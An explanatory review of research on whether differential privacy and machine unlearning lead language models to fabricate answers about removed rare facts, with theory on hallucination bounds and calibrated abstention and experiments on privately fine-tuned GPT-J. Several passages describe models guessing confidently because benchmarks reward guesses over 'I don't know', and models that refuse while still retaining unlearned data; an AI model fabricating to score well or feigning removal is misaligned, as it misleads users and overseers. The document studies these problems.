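# Do differential privacy and machine unlearning make language models fabricate about removed content?

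## What do private training and unlearning remove, and what counts as fabrication?

Differential privacy and machine unlearning are techniques for limiting what a language model retains of particular pieces of its training data. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is after any stretch of text. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, until it predicts a very large collection of documents well. The model learns grammar and general knowledge this way, but it also memorises some passages, including private details, closely enough to reproduce them word for word. Differential privacy changes the training so that no single piece of text has much effect on the finished model. Unlearning changes a finished model so that it behaves as if chosen content had not been in its training data. Part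 of the demand for unlearning comes from law. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point to the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law and to similar deletion rights elsewhere.

Either way, the model lacks the information, but users can still ask about it. Suppose a retired bookbinder named Ilse Tarnbrook appears in exactly one training document, a village newsletter that gives her birthday as 9 March. The developer either trains the model privately or makes it unlearn the newsletter at her request, and a user then asks the model when her birthday is.

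### Differential privacy

Imagine training the model twice, once on all the data and once on the same data without the newsletter. Training involves chance, so each version of the data leads to a range of possible finished models, some more probable than others. Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee that the two ranges nearly coincide. In the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, a randomised training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of outcomes,

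Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε is stricter. At ε = 0.1, the newsletter can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11 per cent. The limit is a factor of 7.4 at ε = 2 and about 3,000 at ε = 8, while ε = ∞ gives no privacy guarantee. δ is a small allowance for the bound to fail, and Abadi and colleagues prefer a value below one divided by the number of records.

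"Outcome" includes anything computed from the finished model, such as its answer about Ilse's birthday. That answer is about as likely, up to a factor of e^ε, as it would be from a model that never saw the newsletter. The inequality doesn't determine what such a model would answer.

The formula also doesn't specify what a record is. For language models, it is often a fixed-length stretch of text. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) cut their data into sequences of 512 tokens in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained privately from the start, uses sequences of 1,024 tokens. According to *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025), the developers packed short documents together and split long ones across several sequences, so Ilse's newsletter might share a record with a recipe and part of a software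 manual.

The guarantee is weaker for anyone who appears in more than one record. VaultGemma guarantees ε ≤ 2 per sequence, but it counts identical sequences as separate records, and a single document could enter the training mixture up to seven times. Bounding the joint effect of seven records means applying the inequality seven times, which raises the limit on ε from 2 to 14. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) describes this approach, called group privacy, as a way to extend protection from one example to a whole user, though with a larger ε. At ε = 14, the inequality allows a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million, which is too large to give meaningful protection.

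So people with more records get weaker protection, as *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) gives the example of a bank account number that recurs across one customer's messages, which a model may still memorise. One remedy is to treat everything a user wrote as a single record. That still ties the protection to the writer, and *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) objects that private information about one person can be scattered across text by several others. Ilse is the easy case because only one document mentions her. If it fits into one sequence, she gets the full protection that the budget provides.

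### One step of private training

The standard private training algorithm is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction of parameter change that would worsen the predictions fastest) and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Abadi and colleagues changed this step as follows.

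1. Draw a random batch of records and compute a separate gradient g for each one.
2. Clip each gradient: replace g by g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). A gradient longer than the limit C shrinks to length C, and a shorter one stays as it is.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the batch size.
4. Move the parameters a small step against the result.

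Clipping limits how much one record can contribute, and the noise is proportional to that limit. A separate calculation then combines the privacy loss from all the steps into the final ε and δ.

VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 steps on 13 trillion tokens, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch and σ at about 0.61, so any given sequence enters roughly four batches. If every step counts equally, the newsletter's total push in any one direction is at most about 4C, while the noise along that direction builds up to a standard deviation of about 194C. A fact that occurs in 10,000 sequences could contribute up to 40,000C, because its pushes add up in the same direction while the noise partly cancels. This arithmetic is crude, since real optimisers do not weight all steps alike, but it fits the plain-language account that Sinha and McKenna (2025) gave in *VaultGemma* when Google released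 the model. They wrote that it "essentially does not know" a fact confined to one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that many sequences bear on.

### Unlearning

Unlearning begins with a list. The forget set is the content to remove, and the retain set is the content whose knowledge should survive. Xu and colleagues define exact unlearning by comparison with a retrained baseline, a model trained from scratch without the forget set: the unlearning procedure must yield the same distribution of possible models as retraining would. Retraining a large model for each request is very expensive, so most methods settle for an approximation. They continue training the existing model on an objective with two parts, which Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, write in this form:

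total loss = (average forget loss over the forget set) + λ · (average retain loss over the retain set)

Training lowers the total. The retain loss is usually the ordinary prediction loss, which keeps the rest of the model's knowledge in place, and λ sets how much that counts against forgetting. The forget loss is where the methods part ways, into roughly four families:

- Suppression makes the original answers less probable, in its simplest form (gradient ascent) by using the ordinary loss with its sign reversed.
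- Feature randomisation scrambles the model's internal activations on forget-set text.
- Refusal training teaches the model to respond to forget-set questions with "I don't know" or something similar.
- Replacement training teaches the model plausible substitute answers.

In Ilse's case, a suppression loss contains a term that lowers the probability of "9 March" but no term that specifies what the model should output instead. Feature randomisation doesn't specify a replacement either. Only refusal training and replacement training specify an output, and the one specified by replacement training is false.

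### Why rare facts are the exposed ones

A singleton fact appears exactly once in the training data. The long tail is the wider class of facts that each appear only a few times. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays as an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Einstein's birthday appears many times, while a less famous person's may appear once, in an obituary.

Rarity would matter less if the model could infer the fact from other text. If private training masks the influence of one past-tense sentence, the model still learns the past tense from millions of others. But a birthday follows no pattern, so text about bookbinders or villages doesn't make 9 March more likely than 10 March. The model can learn the date only from the single record.

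Differential privacy rules out this kind of learning. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, showed that even fairly weak forms of the guarantee prevent an algorithm from memorising singletons well, and that limiting memorisation reduces accuracy when the data have a long tail. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, analysed how this happens in DP-SGD. In their analysis, a network memorises the peculiarities of an example a little more at each step, but clipping shrinks each increment and noise disturbs what has accumulated. Their proofs concern small two-layer image classifiers, so they apply to language models only by analogy, but the analogy is close because the clipping and noise are the same.

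Unlearning also affects the long tail, but for a different reason: people who ask for removal on privacy grounds are often people like Ilse, about whom little text exists. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) found that rare facts were easier to remove than frequent ones. They contrast unlearning one author's phone number with unlearning that Montreal is a city in Canada.

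Differential privacy (DP) stops a model from learning a fact, while unlearning acts on a fact the model has already learned. Xu and colleagues note that DP does not carry out a later request to remove something in particular. A privately trained model misses Ilse's birthday along with every other fact that appears in only one record, harmless or not, and nobody has a list of those facts. Developers who use unlearning know what they are removing, so they can train the model to give a specific response about it, but traces of the old knowledge may remain.

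### Which answers count as fabrication

Suppose the user asks for Ilse's birthday and the model answers "9 March", which is correct. Either the removal failed or the model made a lucky guess, which had a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The model could also answer "21 August", "I don't know", or a string of repeated symbols. Of these, only "21 August" is a fabrication, meaning a specific false statement presented as fact. Most of the literature calls this "hallucination".

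The other wrong-looking outputs differ in how they affect the reader. "I don't know" is an abstention, so the user knows to look elsewhere. Gibberish is a defect, sometimes a serious one, but nobody will mistake it for a date. "21 August" looks just like a right answer. A wrong birthday does little damage, but a false answer about a criminal record could harm Ilse herself. Kalai and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, count "I don't know" as a valid response, and leave nonsense strings out of their main analysis.

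Ramesh and colleagues define hallucination more broadly, as any claim that the model's training data do not support. By that definition, a lucky guess of "9 March" after removal is also a hallucination. The two definitions hardly differ for birthdays, because lucky guesses are rare, but they would differ considerably on yes-or-no questions. Ramesh and colleagues also distinguish failing to learn a fact from hallucinating, since a model that has not learned a fact could produce nothing or something generic. "Some time in spring" would be a generic answer, vague but not false.

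### Probability, wording and calibrated refusal

A confident sentence is poor evidence that the model gave its claim a high probability. "Ilse Tarnbrook was born on 21 August" reads the same whether the model gave that date a probability of 90 per cent or of 1 in 365. The software that generates the text uses the model's token probabilities to pick the words, but the sentence doesn't show them. The wording follows whatever style the training texts and later fine-tuning made likely, which for birthdays is usually flat assertion. Kalai and colleagues remark on how odd it would be for a model to declare itself "1/365 certain" of a date.

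A model is calibrated when its confidence, stated or computed, matches how often it is right. In the standard example, which Kalai and colleagues borrow from the statistician A. P. Dawid, it should rain on about 70 per cent of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) compares a model's probabilities with observed frequencies in the same way.

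A model can be calibrated about a fact it doesn't know. If it has lost Ilse's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, it is perfectly calibrated about her birthday. But if the software then draws a date from those probabilities and prints it, the user gets a fabrication 364 times out of 365.

What would help the user is calibrated refusal: abstaining when the answer would probably be wrong and answering when it would probably be right. Kalai and colleagues make this exact with a scoring rule. Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

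p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a mistake costs 9 points, and a guess at Ilse's birthday loses almost 9 on average. At t = 0, which is how most benchmarks grade, a mistake costs nothing and guessing always pays. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioral calibration" for answering and abstaining correctly at every threshold, and an evaluator can check it from the answers alone, without access to the probabilities.

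A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never fabricates, but its coverage, the share of questions that it answers, is zero. A model can also refuse whenever the name Tarnbrook appears while "9 March" remains recoverable from its parameters, which is why Xu and colleagues warn that refusal alone does not establish removal. Calibrated refusal requires the model to say "I don't know" when asked for Ilse's birthday, once it has lost that date, and still answer 14 March for Einstein's.

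## Does theory predict more fabrication when rare facts are suppressed?

A model that has lost Ilse's birthday could decline to give one. A statistical theory explains why a model usually guesses instead after ordinary training, and roughly how often. The theory covers models trained without privacy and with nothing removed, so applying it to private training or unlearning takes some inference. Applied this way, it predicts that if the model keeps making statements about people like Ilse as readily as before, more of those statements will be false, but it doesn't require the model to keep making them.

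### Estimating what the data left out

Suppose a training set holds a million documents, each stating one fact, and one more document arrives from the same source. The chance that its fact is new is called the missing mass, because it is the total probability of all the facts the training set lacks. Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but in 1953 I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a way to estimate it from the training set alone. The estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents. If 200,000 facts each appear in only one of the million documents, the missing mass is about 20 per cent.

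This works because a document removed at random can be treated as a new one, provided all the documents are independent draws from one source. Its fact is missing from the other 999,999 exactly when that fact was a singleton, which happens 20 per cent of the time. The error of the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n documents, whatever the distribution of facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) use this guarantee to derive a lower bound for fabrication.

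### From unseen facts to false statements

Their argument concerns a model that produces statements unprompted. Such a model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability are, on average, just as frequent in real text. In the example, 20 per cent of statements in real text are about facts outside the training set, so a calibrated model must also give roughly 20 per cent of its probability to statements that weren't in its training data. It has no way to separate the true ones from the false. For arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch on which day, the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20 per cent goes to falsehoods.

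With 99 per cent confidence, the bound is

fabrication rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 · (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

Miscalibration measures, from 0 to 1, how far the model's probabilities are from calibrated ones. With the million documents, a singleton rate of 0.20, a miscalibration of 0.05 and a million false statements about lunch for every true one, the last two terms come to 0.0003 and 0.007. The model must then fabricate at least 14 per cent of the time. For birthdays, there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term alone is 0.82 and the bound drops below zero.

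The proof also makes the idealised assumptions that the training text is entirely true, each document contains at most one fact, the source never changes, and after training every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Someone who eats the same lunch every day breaks the last assumption, because a model can infer the lunches it hasn't read about. Kalai and Vempala relax that assumption somewhat. They also concede that the messiness of real documents, with several facts in each, might lower the minimum rate.

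The bound can't be made much stronger in general. Kalai and Vempala construct a model that memorises every fact in the training set, shares 80 per cent of its probability among those facts and spreads the other 20 per cent evenly over everything unseen. It is almost perfectly calibrated and fabricates at most 20 per cent of the time. This model would know Ilse's birthday and would fabricate only about people the training set never mentions. The singleton rate therefore estimates how much the data left out, not the share of singletons that a model gets wrong. An ordinary model may have memorised many singletons, and those are the facts that private training and unlearning take away.

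### Questions and abstentions

Kalai and colleagues extended the theory to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". They begin by turning the model into a classifier. To decide whether a statement is valid, check whether the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. Then test this classifier on a mixture of half true text and half random errors. They prove that

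error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − (valid statements / false statements) − calibration gap

The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text those statements make up.

In Ilse's case, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates gives each one 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including 9 March, and gets half of the test wrong. The calibration gap is zero because no date is above the threshold. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, which is almost exactly the true rate.

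Now suppose that the model always answers "I don't know", although the training text always states the date. It makes no errors, but it puts all its probability on a response that the text never contains. Its calibration gap is therefore 1, and the formula no longer constrains it. A model can thus avoid errors by abstaining, but only by departing from the training text.

Ordinary training works against that departure. Kalai and colleagues show that the gap equals the slope of the usual prediction loss as the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down. Whenever the gap is not zero, training can therefore lower the loss by closing the gap.

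One might hope to fix this by putting abstentions into the training text. A second theorem covers that case. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, and each training example either states it or says "I don't know". A singleton is now a question that the training data answer exactly once. With N examples and at least m wrong answers to every question, the bound at 99 per cent confidence is

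error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration gap

For birthdays, with 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 0.20, the two correction terms are about 0.005 and 0.015. A calibrated model must then err at least 18 per cent of the time, so this version does apply to birthdays.

One plausible reason the abstentions don't help is that a model trained to predict text learns how often writers say they don't know something, but the model can lack facts that the writers knew. For example, the editor of the village newsletter knew when Ilse was born, and nothing in the newsletter marks her birthday as a date that a model might lose.

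A finished product can still avoid fabrication. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never fabricates because it answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It is badly calibrated in their sense, but this does no harm. Developers can also deliberately break calibration by training models further after the first stage. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

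### What the scoring rewards

Whether later training teaches a model to abstain depends on what developers reward. Right-or-wrong grading always favours a guess. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded this way and gave abstention no credit. On 1,000 questions about lost birthdays, a model that guesses will score about three points, and one that abstains will score zero. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guesser's score falls to about −995.

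Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) illustrate this effect in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* with results from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on the test, but it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. The researchers also tried a simple safeguard on four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Errors and accuracy both fell for all four. The researchers propose stating the penalty for errors in the question, so that a model can tell when to guess and when to abstain.

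This suggests that a developer who compares private or unlearned versions of a model by accuracy alone will tend to keep the one that guesses about the missing facts, though nobody has derived this formally.

### Overconfidence in the right place

Because the bound subtracts miscalibration, a badly calibrated model can fabricate less, but it doesn't necessarily do so. Miao and Kearns tested both halves of this relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*.

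They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They changed how often facts repeated, and as the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100 per cent, fabrication rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. Then they held the singleton rate fixed and made the model overconfident by counting some training facts twice. Doubling about 6 per cent of them halved fabrication in some cases. The extra weight shifts probability towards facts the model has seen and away from new combinations.

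Results for neural networks were more mixed. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small models on invented biographies and repeated a fraction of the examples. With T5-small and a singleton rate of about 28 per cent, repeating 5 per cent of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut fabrication by roughly 40 per cent. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, while it kept improving slowly in the model without the repeats. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased fabrication, early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10 per cent, and doing both had no effect. So there is support for the principle that well-placed overconfidence can reduce fabrication, but the same repetition schedule doesn't work for every architecture.

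Private training works very differently from this remedy. Repetition favours facts in the data, whereas the noise in DP-SGD is untargeted and can also push probability onto unseen statements. Ramesh and colleagues draw this contrast, and fabrication rose in their bigram models as they added noise. Miscalibration caused by such noise loosens the theoretical lower bound on fabrication without reducing the actual rate.

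### Innovation

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that a model can't avoid fabrication just by giving up calibration if it still "innovates", their word for putting probability on statements outside the training data. If the training data are all true, a model that fabricates must also innovate, because every fabrication is a statement that the data lack. The converse, that a model that innovates must fabricate, assumes, as Kalai and Vempala also did, that true statements are scarce and that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true.

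If there are at most 1,000 true statements and 10 million unseen ones, then, with 99 per cent confidence, at least 99 per cent of the probability that the model places on unseen statements falls on false ones. This holds for any model, calibrated or not, and more training data doesn't weaken it. Das and Srivastava give the intuition for a related bound. If a model spreads its probability thinly over unseen statements, most of it falls on false ones because there are so many of them. If it instead concentrates that probability on one statement, it has no basis for choosing that statement, which is almost certainly false.

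They tested the idea on toy models. With the film-fact setup of Miao and Kearns, the innovation rate and the fabrication rate were identical. They also trained word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked human and AI judges whether each output could pass as a review. The share of outputs that failed closely tracked the share that were new. This test doesn't check facts, since a made-up review can still pass as a review. A large model also writes new sentences constantly, and many of them are true because they paraphrase or follow from what it has learned. The theorem matters for arbitrary facts, which a model can't infer in this way.

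Theory does clarify that we should track where the probability goes when a model loses a fact. A model's probabilities always add up to one, so any probability that "9 March" loses must move to other outputs. Nearly all of it becomes fabrication if it moves to other dates for Ilse, but none of it does if it moves to "I don't know".

### Unlearning moves facts into the unseen mass

The retrained baseline is the easiest case because the theory applies to it directly. Any fact that appeared only in the forget set is now unseen, and a fact that appeared once there and once elsewhere is now a singleton.

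Suppressing rare facts has a tiny effect on the overall bound and can even lower it when it should rise. Removing 1,000 singleton documents from the million leaves 199,000 singletons among 999,000 documents, so the singleton rate falls from 20 to 19.9 per cent. Yet the true missing mass has gone up, since more facts are now unseen. The singleton rate fails as an estimate here because it assumes that the remaining documents are a random sample, and the forget set was not chosen at random.

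An average over everything the model might say also doesn't measure how often it fabricates about Ilse. If the questions cover only the forget set, every one is about a fact the retrained model has not seen. One can infer from the theory that a calibrated retrained model would name a date about as often as its training text does for similar people, and that almost all of those dates would be wrong. A model that names a date in 80 per cent of its answers would therefore fabricate in about 80 per cent of them.

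The theory doesn't cover unlearning methods that edit an existing model. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, which undoes the pressure towards calibration on that data. Refusal training raises the probability of "I don't know" regardless of what the original text contained. The theory therefore makes a prediction for a model retrained without the removed content, but only suggests a risk of fabrication for methods that approximate retraining.

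### What one private record can teach

Differential privacy leaves the training data, and so the singleton rate, exactly as they were. What it changes is how much a model can learn from a fact that it sees once. The definition yields a limit in one step. Let the outcome be "the model answers 9 March when asked for Ilse's birthday", and let p be the probability of that outcome when the newsletter is absent from training. Then

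probability of the correct answer with the newsletter ≤ e^ε · p + δ

Both probabilities average over the random choices in training and the sampling of the answer. The limit therefore applies to the average over repeated training runs, and a single trained model could do better.

A model that names a date 36.5 per cent of the time, and picks that date at random, is correct with probability p = 0.001. If δ is negligible, ε = 2 limits the probability of correct recall to 0.0074. If the birthday appears in three records, group privacy replaces ε with 3ε and the limit rises to 0.40.

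| Privacy budget ε | Highest possible recall, one record | Highest possible recall, three records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 40% |
| 4 | 5.5% | no useful limit |
| 8 | no useful limit | no useful limit |

At ε = 8 the formula gives a number above 1, so it sets no limit on recall. Applying the definition to the opposite outcome, a failure to answer correctly, does give a limit, but it is 99.97 per cent. Actual recall may be far lower, so a model trained at ε = 8 may still fail to learn singletons, but the guarantee doesn't prove that it will.

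The formula also implies that a fact must appear in at least ln(q/p)/ε records for recall to reach q. With p = 0.001, 90 per cent recall requires at least 4 records at ε = 2 and at least 14 at ε = 0.5. The model may still fail to learn a fact that appears in that many records.

Since the limit holds for each fact, it also holds on average over all of them. If 200,000 facts each appear once and p = 0.001, a model trained at ε = 2 can recall at most about 1,500 in expectation, so almost all of them are effectively unseen.

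The missing-mass argument can give a rough estimate of how much this adds. If one document is again removed from the million, its fact appears exactly once among the rest when that fact appeared twice in all. If 50,000 facts appear exactly twice, they account for 100,000 documents, so facts that the model has seen once make up about 10 per cent of future text. If a model had lost all of them, the facts in 30 per cent of future text would be unknown to it, compared with 20 per cent for an ordinary model. If it stayed calibrated, Kalai and Vempala's reasoning would put its fabrication rate near 30 per cent. This is an inference from their argument, and it fails if private training leaves the model overconfident or otherwise poorly calibrated.

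The recall limit applies only to correct answers. At ε = 2 it ensures that the model fails to give Ilse's birthday at least 99.3 per cent of the time, but it doesn't determine whether the model gives a wrong date or admits that it doesn't know. The same inequality limits how much the newsletter can change the rate of abstention. If a model trained without the newsletter would say "I don't know" 95 per cent of the time, including the newsletter at ε = 2 can raise the chance of any other response from 5 to at most 37 per cent, so the model still abstains at least 63 per cent of the time. Likewise, if a model trained without the newsletter would nearly always invent a date, a model trained with it would still usually do so.

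The comparison model is also privately trained. Besides lacking the newsletter, it has lost most other rare facts and whatever else the noise damaged, possibly including its ability to abstain when it should. Differential privacy limits how much the two private models can differ from each other, but not how much either can differ from an ordinary model that never saw the newsletter.

### Valid text under privacy

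In *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether privacy could make falsehood unavoidable even for an ideal learner. They used a game that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan devised, in which a language is any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one language from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time. After each string, the generator must output a new one. It succeeds if, from some point on, every output belongs to the secret language.

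Mehrotra and colleagues prove that a private generator can succeed for every countable collection of languages, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for every ε above zero, even when the privacy guarantee covers the entire infinite sequence of outputs. The generator looks for an infinite set of strings that the plausible candidate languages share and outputs only strings from that set, so it never has to identify the language the adversary picked. Identifying the language is much harder, and no private algorithm can reliably do it against an adversary if one language in the collection contains another.

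Privacy does increase the number of examples a generator needs. For some finite collections of k languages, a private generator needs on the order of k/ε examples to become reliable, while one example is enough without privacy. With 1,000 languages and ε = 2, that is on the order of 500 examples. The proof uses the same inequality as the limit on Ilse's birthday. When there are very many possible correct outputs, at least one starts with a very small probability, and each additional record can raise that probability by a factor of at most e^ε.

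The theorem rules out the pessimistic claim that differential privacy by itself forces a generator to produce falsehoods forever, but it doesn't predict how a real model trained with DP-SGD on a finite amount of text will behave. The generator in the game can also choose which statements to output, while a chatbot has to respond to the question about Ilse. The theorem doesn't cover arbitrary facts either. If each person on an endless list could have any birthday, there are uncountably many possible sets of true statements, and the theorem doesn't apply. Mehrotra and colleagues leave such collections open, along with how much of a language a private generator can cover.

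Abstention changes that last case. If every candidate language also contains the sentence "I don't know when this person was born" for each person on the list, the candidates share an infinite set of valid sentences. A private generator can then output only those sentences forever, without learning any birthdays.

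## Do language models trained with differential privacy fabricate more?

The definition of differential privacy doesn't determine whether a model that failed to learn a fact will invent a replacement, so the question needs experiments. Ramesh and colleagues ran the most extensive ones, on a model that learned new material with differential privacy and on another that used it throughout training. In both cases, the private model's text contained a larger share of unsupported claims than text from models trained on the material without differential privacy. But it was about as accurate as text from models that weren't trained on the material at all, and sometimes more so.

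### Learning new articles privately

The first experiments used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters whose training data contain nothing later than 2020. Ramesh and colleagues collected 124 Wikipedia articles on AI, mostly about products and companies that didn't exist in 2020, and 231 science articles created on Wikipedia after that year. They mixed these with 20,000 other Wikipedia articles and continued training GPT-J on them all, a step called fine-tuning. They trained one version without differential privacy, one at ε = 16 and one at ε = 8. Each version learned to write an article from its title. The AI articles deliberately overlap in topic so that a private model had some chance of learning about each topic. For instance, three of them concern the Chinese company DeepSeek.

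A second language model split each generated article into short claims and checked each claim against the real Wikipedia article. The FactScore is the percentage of claims that the Wikipedia article supports, so a true claim that the Wikipedia article omits lowers the score.

| Version of GPT-J | Trained on the new articles? | FactScore, AI topics | FactScore, science topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without privacy | yes | 37.7 | 56.1 |
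| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | yes | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | yes | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Original model | no | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned on other articles only | no | 30.3 | 52.6 |

The private versions score two to six points below the non-private one. If every generated article counts as a separate observation, all four gaps are statistically significant, including the one for AI topics at ε = 16 (p ≈ 0.009). That test overstates the certainty somewhat, because articles about the same topic tend to go wrong together. Ramesh and colleagues therefore also compared the worst article each version wrote on each topic. Three of the four gaps remained significant, but the one for AI topics at ε = 16 did not (p = 0.079).

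The gap also depends on the judge. With a smaller Llama model as the judge, the private versions scored lower on science topics at every sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. They also scored lower with a Qwen judge at the two lowest temperatures, but at 0.7 the scores were 45.5 without privacy, 45.5 at ε = 16 and 45.8 at ε = 8.

The versions differed in batch size and number of passes through the data, as well as in noise and clipping. The non-private version trained on 8 examples at a time for 15 passes, and the private ones on 4,096 at a time for 20 passes, so the non-private version made 384 times as many updates to its parameters. Large batches are a normal part of private training, so the comparison is still fair for a developer choosing between the two. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the noise from the effect of fewer updates. Separating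 them would take a non-private run with the larger batches.

One supplementary table shows the opposite result. It covers versions that trained only on articles from GPT-J's original data and then wrote about the new topics. On AI topics, the non-private version scored 32.7, and the private ones scored 36.7 and 37.4. The table may contain errors, since two of its averages for science topics are higher than the quartiles beside them allow. But if the figures for AI topics are right, differences between runs can be as large as the effect of privacy.

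### More fabrication than what?

At ε = 8 the model did no better on AI topics than the original GPT-J, which had seen nothing about most of them. The fairest comparison is probably with the version fine-tuned only on other articles, since it had also been trained to write like an encyclopaedia, though for just one pass. Relative to that version, training on the new articles raised the AI score by 7.4 points without privacy, 3.5 at ε = 16 and 1.3 at ε = 8. For science topics the gains were 3.5, 1.0 and 0.9 points. Private training therefore lost between about half and four fifths of the gain from the new articles, but it didn't leave the model less accurate than one that had never seen them.

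Ramesh and colleagues conclude that private models don't simply omit what they failed to learn but generate incorrect content in its place. Their own counts suggest that omission accounts for much of the gap. An article on an AI topic contained 11.1 claims on average without privacy and 10.2 at ε = 8. Multiplying by the FactScores gives a rough breakdown:

| Claims per generated article | No privacy | ε = 8 |
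|---|---|---|
| AI topics, supported | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| AI topics, unsupported | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Science topics, supported | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Science topics, unsupported | 4.3 | 4.1 |

The number of unsupported claims hardly changed, while the number of supported ones fell. A separate count of distinct claims shows the same pattern. Across all the AI articles, the non-private version made 1,992 unsupported claims and the ε = 8 version made 2,011, while supported claims fell from 1,198 to 1,019. On science topics, both kinds of claim became rarer. A randomly chosen claim from the private model is still more likely to be unsupported than one from the non-private model. These totals don't show what happened to any particular fact. The model may have replaced some lost facts with inventions and dropped others, along with some false claims it would otherwise have made.

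Training gave these models almost no way to hold back except by writing slightly less. The prompt was a title, every training example paired a title with an article full of assertions, and nothing in the training rewarded "I don't know". The private models wrote about 80 words per article, compared with 87 or more for models trained without privacy. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (Çano and Habernal, 2025) examined length, grammar and vocabulary in five privately tuned models, but did not measure factual accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues cite it as earlier evidence of shorter output. They did not try training a private model to express uncertainty or decline to answer, but they expect such training could narrow the gap without closing it.

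### What human readers found

Because the automatic judge can be wrong, five computer science graduate students checked articles on AI topics from the non-private and ε = 16 versions. Ramesh and colleagues chose 15 topics on which both versions had a FactScore of at least 50 per cent and 15 on which both scored lower. Topics chosen this way can't be used to estimate how often each version fabricates overall, but checking them can reveal differences that the automatic score misses.

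The students recorded both whether each claim was true and whether the Wikipedia article supported it:

| Share of claims | No privacy | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring articles, true | 51% | 43% |
| Higher-scoring articles, supported | 54% | 32% |
| Lower-scoring articles, true | 18% | 17% |
| Lower-scoring articles, supported | 19% | 9% |

The private version does worse on every row, but the gap is much smaller when its statements are judged by truth rather than by support in the source article. For the better articles, the gap is 22 points for support and 8 for truth. Some of what the private model wrote was evidently correct but absent from the source article. The FactScore may therefore exaggerate how much privacy adds to fabrication, if fabrication means a false statement rather than one unsupported by a particular text.

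The automatic judge was also least reliable on text from the private version. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, its verdicts on support agreed with those of the two human annotators at 0.23 and 0.34, compared with 0.49 and 0.48 for the non-private version.

### A video game called AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is an AI system from Google DeepMind that designs algorithms. When asked to write about AlphaEvolve, the ε = 16 version repeatedly described a first-person shooter with two types of enemies. The ε = 8 version described a free-to-play shooter and named its developer. The non-private version came closer by describing a computational system, but it also fabricated a purpose, saying that AlphaEvolve generates molecular structures.

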